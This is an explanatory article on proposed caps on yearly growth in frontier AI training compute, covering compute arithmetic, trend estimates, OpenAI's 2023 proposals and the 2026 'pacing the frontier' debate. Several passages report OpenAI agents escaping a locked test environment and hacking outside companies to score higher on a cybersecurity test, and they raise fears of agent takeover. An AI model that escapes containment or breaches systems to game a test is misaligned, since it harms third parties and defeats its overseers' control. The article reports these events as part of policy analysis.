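# Caps on the annual growth rate of frontier AI training compute

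## What would the cap limit, and how fast is training compute growing now?

A cap on the growth rate of frontier AI training compute is a proposed rule that would let the compute used in the largest AI training runs grow by at most a fixed factor each year. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and frontier runs are among the largest of their time. If the factor were 2, next year's largest permitted run could use twice as much compute as this year's largest run, and the following year's could use four times as much. Without such a rule, the compute used in the largest runs has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year.

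Proposals of this kind target compute because regulators can measure it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) note that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, that an outside party such as a cloud provider can verify it without seeing trade secrets, and that it roughly tracks what the finished model can do. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend using it as a first filter to identify models that need scrutiny, which relies on it less heavily than a cap would.

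### How developers train and run a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. The parameters start out more or less random. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. The model predicts the next token, and the training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions.

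Post-training continues from there with more selective material. Developers show the model good answers, or train it on people's ratings of its answers. In reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that has grown most, the model attempts problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a large public database of AI training runs. For the "reasoning models" that followed, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

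Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters no longer change, and every question from a user costs a little more compute.

A growth cap would apply to the pre-training and post-training of a single model. It would not cover inference, or the smaller experiments developers run to test a method before a large training run, unless the rule's drafters chose to include them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which forecasts how many large models developers will release, assumes that 40 percent of AI compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other work. These shares come from an earlier forecast, not from measurements. If they are right, the cap would cover well under half of the industry's computing.

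### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of these operations a chip can perform each second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed.

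For language models there is a standard shortcut. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, then

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The 6 comes from two steps. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which is 2 operations. To work out how each parameter contributed to the error, it goes back through the model at about twice that cost, which adds 4.

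OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, after training it on about 300 billion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training run took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.1 × 10²³. Inference needs only the forward step, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from GPT-3 takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or around a billionth of the training compute.

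For the many newer models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N in the shortcut has to be the number of active parameters. The shortcut also works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model may write thousands of tokens of attempted solution before any parameter changes.

### The rule as a formula

Let C₀ be the largest run permitted in the base year and g the growth factor. The largest permitted run t years later is

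C(t) = C₀ · gᵗ

A fixed ceiling is the case g = 1, in which the permitted amount stays at C₀. A reporting threshold places duties on developers whose models exceed it but doesn't forbid any training run. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission and test the model, among other duties.

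People who write about compute switch between growth factors, orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and doubling times. If compute grows by a factor of g per year, it grows by log₁₀ g orders of magnitude per year and doubles every 12 × log 2 / log g months.

| Growth factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Total growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 0.20 | 18 months | about 10 times |
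| 2 | 0.30 | 12 months | 32 times |
| 3 | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 243 times |
| 4.5 | 0.65 | 5.5 months | about 1,845 times |

If two developers start with the same training compute, and one multiplies it by 4.5 each year while the other doubles it, the first will use 2.25 times as much as the second after one year and 58 times as much after five. The largest training run with a public estimate today used about 10²⁷ FLOP. From that starting point, a cap that allowed compute to double each year would permit 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in year five, while growth of 4.5 times a year would reach 1.8 × 10³⁰.

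### How fast the largest runs have grown

The usual estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year comes from a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI. Epoch collected compute estimates for notable models, plotted them on a logarithmic scale against release date, fitted trend lines, and resampled the data to get a range of error. It counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest to date when it came out.

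Training compute for frontier models grew an estimated 5.3 times a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 4.9 to 5.7. Growth slowed around 2018, and from then on 4.2 times a year fits better (3.6 to 4.9). Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs beyond about 10²² FLOP began to need large dedicated clusters. For the largest language models, training compute grew an estimated 5.0 times a year from mid-2020, with a much wider interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

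The post-2018 figure depends partly on the decision to leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from DeepMind that used enormous compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them lowers recent growth to 3.3 times a year. Projections from GPT-3, however, support growth of 4 to 5 times a year. At 4 times a year, the largest run would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and at 5 times it would have reached 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. Google's Gemini Ultra, nine months later, also falls between the two projections for its date.

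The current figure is at the top of that range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000 times in total. An undated summary of Epoch AI's findings gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 for the annual growth factor.

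### Has growth changed since 2025?

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which would make it the first model in the series to use less than the one before it. Epoch AI attributed this to new reasoning techniques in post-training, which could match an older model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, and to OpenAI's lack of time to apply them to a model as big as GPT-4.5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute. The biggest runs in those years did not always produce the best models. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, had the most pre-training data of any model to date, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

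OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from around $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop in total than GPT-4.5 did. Under a cap that counted only the final training run, OpenAI's compute use would have appeared to fall that year, even though its research spending nearly doubled.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because developers were scaling post-training so fast (by one estimate, tenfold every four months) that it would soon make up a large part of the compute budget. After that, the total would have to rise again. The first large data point since then fits this prediction. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, puts GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations, more than fifty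 million times as many as GPT-1. This is the newest and highest public estimate for a frontier run, about twice the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4.

The size is plausible. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, this was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips, which were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 of them ran for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, both of which are guesses, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations.

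Training runs are growing again, but these estimates do not show fivefold growth a year. Compute roughly doubled between Grok 4, released in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, a little over a year later. OpenAI's own models grew about threefold a year, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 to nearly 10²⁷ in 2026. The dashboard's rate is fitted to all the data since 2020, so one or two slower years would hardly change it. Based on the public estimates, growth has more likely than not slowed since 2025.

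The public numbers are too poor to say more than that with confidence. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from a model's size and data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. For some recent models it has neither set of figures. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, says that researchers cannot produce even a crude estimate for almost any of the past year's leading models. A larger run than GPT-6 Astra could easily have gone unnoticed. Estimates are uncertain even for old models. Bhatia's figure for GPT-2, released in 2019, is about 5 × 10²¹, while Epoch AI lists 1.9 × 10²¹.

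Such errors are large for a growth cap. A factor of 30 equals two years of growth at the fivefold annual trend, or almost five years if compute may only double each year. A regulator who took C₀ from public estimates could therefore set the starting point too high or too low by more than several years of permitted growth. The companies know their own training compute, however, and Ritchie notes that they already have to calculate it for regulatory reporting.

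### What has driven the growth

A training run can use more compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running for longer. Epoch AI estimates that, for frontier models since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter. The three rates multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.2 that the same analysis finds for total compute, because many models lack data on at least one of the three.

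Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The Epoch AI dashboard now lists growth of 3.5 times a year in training costs and, since 2023, 1.49 times a year in computing power per dollar spent on AI chips. The two rates multiply to 5.2 times a year, which is close to the measured growth in compute. Bigger budgets account for about three quarters of that growth (again on a logarithmic scale), and they include the cost of longer runs, since a developer pays for every extra week. If chips keep improving at that pace, a cap with a growth factor of 2 would still let the budget for the largest run rise by about a third every year.

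One of these drivers, longer training runs, is close to its limit. The length of frontier language model runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

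Developers may find it hard to keep training compute growing this fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, well below the pace of 2023. The record for computing power in a single data center has grown faster. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by taking a rising share of it or spreading across several sites.

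The largest runs still have room to grow in the short run, though. Construction continued through 2025 while those runs barely grew, and OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 chips online for what comes after GPT-6 Astra. The dashboard forecasts that present trends will last until 2030, and the severity of a cap depends heavily on whether that is right. After five years under a cap that let compute double annually, the largest run would be about a hundredth of its uncapped size if compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, and about an eighth if it would have grown threefold.

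## Who has proposed limiting the growth rate, and what became of the proposals?

The best-known proposal to limit the growth of training compute is part of a single sentence that OpenAI published in February 2023. OpenAI reworded the idea three months later. By 2026, when slowing AI became a serious political question, most people who wanted to slow it were asking for other limits.

### OpenAI's two texts of 2023

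In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that an agreement among the leading developers to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models" might become important at some point. The company wanted a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, so that people and institutions would have time to adapt. It expected that developers would have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Its short-term recommendations also included outside audits before a release, independent review before some training runs, and public standards for when to stop a run.

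"Compute used for creating new models" could mean the compute used in the largest single training run, or all the compute a developer uses for research, including experiments. One can rise while the other falls, as probably happened at OpenAI in the year it released GPT-5.

On 22 May 2023 OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than AGI. They suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project and bring existing efforts into it, or everyone could agree to limit "the rate of growth in AI capability at the frontier" to a certain amount per year. A new international organization would back the agreement, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They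 wanted the new organization to inspect, audit and restrict any effort above a threshold of capability or compute.

In February OpenAI had proposed limiting the growth of training compute, and in May its founders proposed limiting the growth of capability instead. A developer can calculate training compute before a run starts, but it can measure capability only by testing the finished model, and there is no agreed unit in which one model is twice as capable as another. The two limits would also affect different models. GPT-5 would have passed a limit on compute growth easily, but it was better than its predecessor and would have counted against a limit on capability growth. Grok 4 was large but not markedly better than its rivals, so it might have counted against a compute limit but not a capability limit. A capability limit is more ambitious because it covers gains from better algorithms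 as well as from bigger runs, but it is much harder to enforce. Altman and his co-authors kept a role for compute in the May proposal, as something inspectors would track along with energy consumption.

Neither text contains a growth rate, a base to measure it from, or a date more specific than "at some point." In February OpenAI named no enforcer, since the developers would agree among themselves. In May its founders described a kind of enforcer, but not who would create it, which countries would have to join, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded the limit. One specific rate, 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 1.58-fold) a year, came from outside the company that spring.

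### How people received the idea in 2023

The most prominent response was the *FLI open letter*, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter quoted OpenAI's sentence about compute growth, agreed with it, and added that the point OpenAI spoke of had already come. It then called for a stricter limit, a temporary ceiling under which all AI labs would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Altman replied that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time.

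Few people objected to the compute limit itself. The relevant objections were to slowing down in general, and the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) reconstructed the main ones on OpenAI's behalf in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, beginning with the race argument. Suppose the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones. If they slow down now, they use up their lead studying weak models, when those two years would be far more useful just before dangerous systems arrive. This is an argument against one developer slowing down alone. It is much weaker against an agreement among all the leading developers, which is what OpenAI had proposed, though it regains force if any developer stays outside the agreement.

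Alexander's second reconstruction was that if researchers find the easy improvements in method early, compute will then limit progress, and compute grows slowly and visibly. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion for the next set. If researchers hold back, a later AI could find those improvements by itself and become much more capable before anyone noticed. Alexander presented this as a case for fast research now. It also implies that a compute cap would hold capability back best after researchers have used up the easy gains in method.

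He added a third, the fire alarm argument, that the world will respond only after an AI does something frightening, so it is better for that to happen years before the most dangerous systems exist. Alexander was skeptical of all three. He pointed out that leads had not lasted, since several rivals had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. He also said the alignment researchers he knew (people who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend) already had more than enough to study. Finally, he objected that every version of the plan depended on companies behaving well later, when the stakes and profits would be higher.

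In forum discussions of the May text, one commenter defended OpenAI by arguing that if a few developers step aside, computing capacity keeps accumulating, and whoever comes next can use this "compute overhang" to advance quickly. The commenter accepted that regulation would slow everyone, but thought that getting nearly everyone to pass up the available gains would be even harder than alignment. Another participant replied that fast progress makes the overhang worse, because chipmakers and engineers learn from it how to build and use ever larger systems.

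Doubts about OpenAI's sincerity took up at least as much of the discussion. Alexander compared the February text to a promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He noted that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He wrote that a company that believed in gradual adaptation would release one system and wait until society had adjusted before releasing another. He also argued that each new model used up time that alignment researchers needed. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted.

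Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as likely to kill everyone, had commented on Altman's draft before publication. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares (2023) approved of many of the draft's sentences but doubted that OpenAI would live up to them. He wrote that coordinating to slow down at critical junctures sounded nice in principle, but the only plan he had heard was to keep releasing models and hope to learn something. He did not comment on the compute clause. A participant in the forum discussions asked why OpenAI favored an international limit but did not offer to work with other labs on one in the meantime.

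Alexander nevertheless found the passage on audits and compute growth encouraging, and wanted critics to thank OpenAI and hold it to its promises. He asked for precise conditions that would trigger the company's commitments, and left a note in his essay to check in March 2024 whether anything had come of it.

In February 2023, OpenAI suggested capping growth through a voluntary agreement with no outside enforcer. Such an agreement depends entirely on its members' good faith, so OpenAI's sincerity matters a great deal for this version, though it has little bearing on whether a growth cap is a good rule. The company's later training runs justify some doubt about that sincerity. If OpenAI had doubled its largest run every year from GPT-4 onward, it would have reached about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷, about four times as much.

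### From OpenAI's 2025 recommendations to the employees' letter

OpenAI raised the idea of slowing down again in November 2025, for a different reason. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it wrote that alignment research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It wanted the leading labs to share safety research and agree on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics", and it asked for minimal new regulation of models about as capable as those available at the time. It did not propose a limit on compute or its annual growth.

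On 8 June 2026, OpenAI called for an international organization that could coordinate the leading developers, a week after a similar statement from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that one of the organization's goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety work could keep up. They also predicted that AI systems doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years, and might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's own research by March 2028. If that is right, the size of the largest training run will become a less reliable measure of how fast frontier AI is advancing.

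Altman described the organization in more detail in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a US-led forum that would set accepted standards, analyze capabilities and risks, and give access to the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. Access would be the incentive to join, which the 2023 texts had lacked. A week later the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a slower research timeline, more transparency from the labs, and a wider spread of power among companies and countries.

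On 21 July OpenAI revealed an incident much like the one in the fire alarm argument. Its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Altman said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare for the new capabilities.

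A week later, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The statement does not mention compute, a growth rate or a date. Mowshowitz (2026) stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow development later and were not yet asking anyone to slow it.

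The request was modest, which helps explain who signed. Early signatories included Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. The website listed 1,171 names at one point, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the evening of 28 July, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's and DeepMind's. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's AI company appears to have signed.

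Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, hedges as its 2023 sentence did, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Soares thought the wording too soft, as he had when commenting on Altman's draft three years earlier. He objected that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, when many signatories meant the end of human civilization.

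### The laboratory heads in September 2026

By August OpenAI had slowed some of its frontier work over safety concerns (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI needs to hit pause*). On 9 September Lehane, its head of global affairs, set out the company's policy in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He asked Congress for mandatory regulation based on what models can do, and asked governments to agree on "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. He wrote that safety should come first if a developer could not meet those bars without slowing capability growth.

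Three days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow down, whereas the employees had asked only for the option to do so. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

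His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law would prevent such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing would not mean halting training.

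Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported the responses on that Saturday, 12 September. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and at 7 p.m. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, objected that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their support for a slowdown was a bid to capture regulators or influence the election.

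Amodei had conceded part of Sacks's first point. American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, he wrote, or Chinese projects that weren't slowed would pull ahead. That limits the total delay but doesn't directly set an annual growth rate, because a country with a one-year lead could use it for a single pause or spread it over several years of slower growth.

Amodei's essay comes closest to a growth cap with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as one of the harder agreements he thought rival powers might reach, much harder than a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. His argument, which also supports a growth cap, was that a country would lose little strategic advantage by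 going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that slowing down could make everyone much safer.

Over the following days, Altman insisted that pacing did not mean stopping and that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators. On 23 September he made the same case to the UN Security Council, calling for global standards and saying that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

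### Has anyone adopted a growth factor?

No company, law or treaty appears to have adopted a yearly growth factor for training compute. The evidence is indirect, but fairly strong for the companies. The July signatories included the heads of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, who would know of such a limit at their own firms, and they stated that the world lacked the tools to pace the frontier. Amodei was still proposing limits on the rate of progress in September. AI safety laws work differently. The EU's AI Act uses compute to decide which models carry extra duties, and the four California bills that Lehane endorsed cover independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for children, and the screening of gene synthesis. The companies have made narrower commitments, such as admitting evaluators or stopping work they cannot make safe, but these do not limit the yearly growth of compute.

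The debate has moved away from compute growth without anyone having tried to limit it. The most likely reason is that people now worry about a different cause of rapid progress. In 2023 the obvious way to get a much better model was a much bigger training run. By 2026 Altman, Pachocki and Amodei all expected the speed of progress to depend mainly on AI systems doing AI research, which a cap on the largest run would only partly restrain. The Hugging Face incident also drew attention to how models behave and whether people can monitor them, which can't be judged from the amount of compute used in training.

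In OpenAI's latest proposal, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman, two of the three people who wrote the May 2023 text, called for shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew, and developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A growth cap lets training compute rise every year regardless of the state of safety research, whereas the capability limits in this proposal might not rise for years. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell when a model reaches a threshold. It left the exact threshold open (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

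## Why limit yearly growth instead of setting a ceiling or leaving growth alone?

A growth cap is a compromise between a fixed ceiling and no limit at all. The argument for it is that a model's abilities, including dangerous ones, tend to increase with training compute, so slower yearly growth in compute should keep next year's best model closer in ability to this year's. Testers would know more about what is coming, a surprise would do less damage, and institutions would have longer to adjust to each level of capability. Developers and governments are also likely to accept a rule that always allows some growth more readily than a halt.

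Some people would rather leave growth alone. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that because it sells the chips. Its chief executive's advice is to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

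A better reason for leaving growth alone is that slowing it could delay medical cures. Amodei, who wants to slow growth, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, more people will die with every year of delay. A cap on training would let existing models work on medicine, but better models would arrive later. That delay is justified only if slower growth reduces the risk.

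### Do smaller steps make capability more predictable?

Suppose a dangerous ability appears once training compute passes some amount that nobody knows in advance. If each new model uses five times the compute of the last, the first model past that amount could have nearly five times the compute the ability requires. If compute only doubles between models, the first one past it would have less than twice the required compute, so researchers would probably encounter the ability in a weaker form that is easier to study and contain.

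A yearly cap doesn't guarantee small steps between models, though. Under a growth factor of 2, a developer that trains one large model every three years can still increase compute eightfold from one model to the next. Without a cap, a developer that follows the fivefold yearly trend and trains every six months increases it by a factor of only about 2.2 each time. To keep the steps small, a regulator would also have to limit each run's compute relative to that of the largest model testers have examined.

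Researchers are much better at forecasting a model's average error on text than the particular abilities that make it dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. They forecast average error with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes forecasting the model's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Smaller steps in compute would add little to forecasts that already work over such a range. In 2025 even overall quality followed compute only loosely, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 show.

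Smaller steps in training compute probably make surprises smaller on average, but a modest step can still bring a large surprise, because some surprises have little to do with the amount of compute. Amodei writes that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. Nobody could have predicted that behavior from the number of operations in a training run.

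### What is extra time worth?

Political institutions are slow, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, while AI models went from hardly producing one sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies in the four years to 2026. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that legislation becomes difficult when passing a bill takes longer than a model generation, and that a regulator who relies on quarterly reports may miss problems that arise between them. If training compute follows the trend of growing fivefold a year, the largest training run grows 25-fold in the two years a legislature spends on a bill. If a cap holds growth to a doubling each year, the largest run grows only fourfold, and a law written for the first year's models has a better chance of suiting the third year's.

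Another of Leicht's examples gives weaker support for a growth cap. He worries that defenders against cyberattacks will still be struggling to cope with Mythos, an Anthropic model, when an open-source equivalent appears. A cap on the largest run would not delay that equivalent, because its developer would be training at a size the rule already allows. If the leaders slow down while other developers grow freely up to the limit, the gap between them shrinks, and defenders may get less warning.

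Slower progress can help institutions and defenders even if nobody does extra safety research, which is why Leicht treats pacing and safety legislation as separate policies. The risk of losing control of AI systems, however, falls only if someone learns how to build systems that reliably do what people intend. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that this work takes time at every stage of development. Developers need enough time with one generation of AI to make sure the next will be safe. Even if AI systems do most of the research, the amount of time they have still matters.

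A growth cap doesn't require developers to use the extra time for safety work. They could spend it on products, or on better training methods that make dangerous models arrive sooner. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while continuing other research delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and a single postponement is much weaker than a permanent cap. Still, the estimate is a reason not to count every month of delayed training as a month of extra safety.

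Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little from the models of that year. Those models could not act coherently as agents, and they weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He writes that trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

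In its 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in which laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit, and developers would help policymakers speed up regulation. None of that work required a model capable of deception. The alignment researchers Scott Alexander knew that year also said they had more than enough to study.

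Amodei's objection is stronger against a six-month pause than against a growth cap. The pause would have ended long before the models became worth studying. A cap adopted in 2023 could still have been in force in 2026, and would have lengthened the period he considers valuable. It also takes time to build the means of slowing down, so people who want to use them in 2026 needed to start earlier. Carlsmith makes a related case for "building the brakes" before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

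By late 2026 the dispute was mostly about how much time is enough. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems speeding up the research. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, points to Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

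Amodei and his critics may both be right that an extra year is worth far more now than in 2023 and that one or two won't be enough. Nobody has measured how much alignment research it takes to reduce the risk by a given amount, so both sides rely on judgment. Their disagreement affects the choice of growth factor, because a moderate cap might provide a year or two, whereas many years would probably require a factor close to 1, which is almost a fixed ceiling.

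### Is a cap easier to accept than a halt?

The heads of the AI companies prefer slowing down to stopping. Altman criticized the proposed pause in 2023 but backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Leicht argues that even people who want fast progress have reason to support pacing. The worst outcome for them is a frightened government taking control of the industry, and slower progress makes that less likely. He expects politicians to act soon in any case, and if nobody has designed a careful way to slow AI, they may shut down a laboratory or ban new models.

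This is decent evidence that executives dislike a halt, but weak evidence that they would accept a cap, because the slowdown they endorsed didn't specify a number. As Leicht observes, nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, and some of the agreement may disappear once a regulator proposes a specific growth factor.

Rival countries gain less at first by breaking a growth cap than by breaking a fixed ceiling, so each has less to fear from the other's cheating. Suppose a country has enough new chips to triple its largest training run in a year. If it secretly ignores a cap that lets training compute double each year, it ends the year with 1.5 times the permitted compute. If it ignores a fixed ceiling, it ends with three times the permitted compute.

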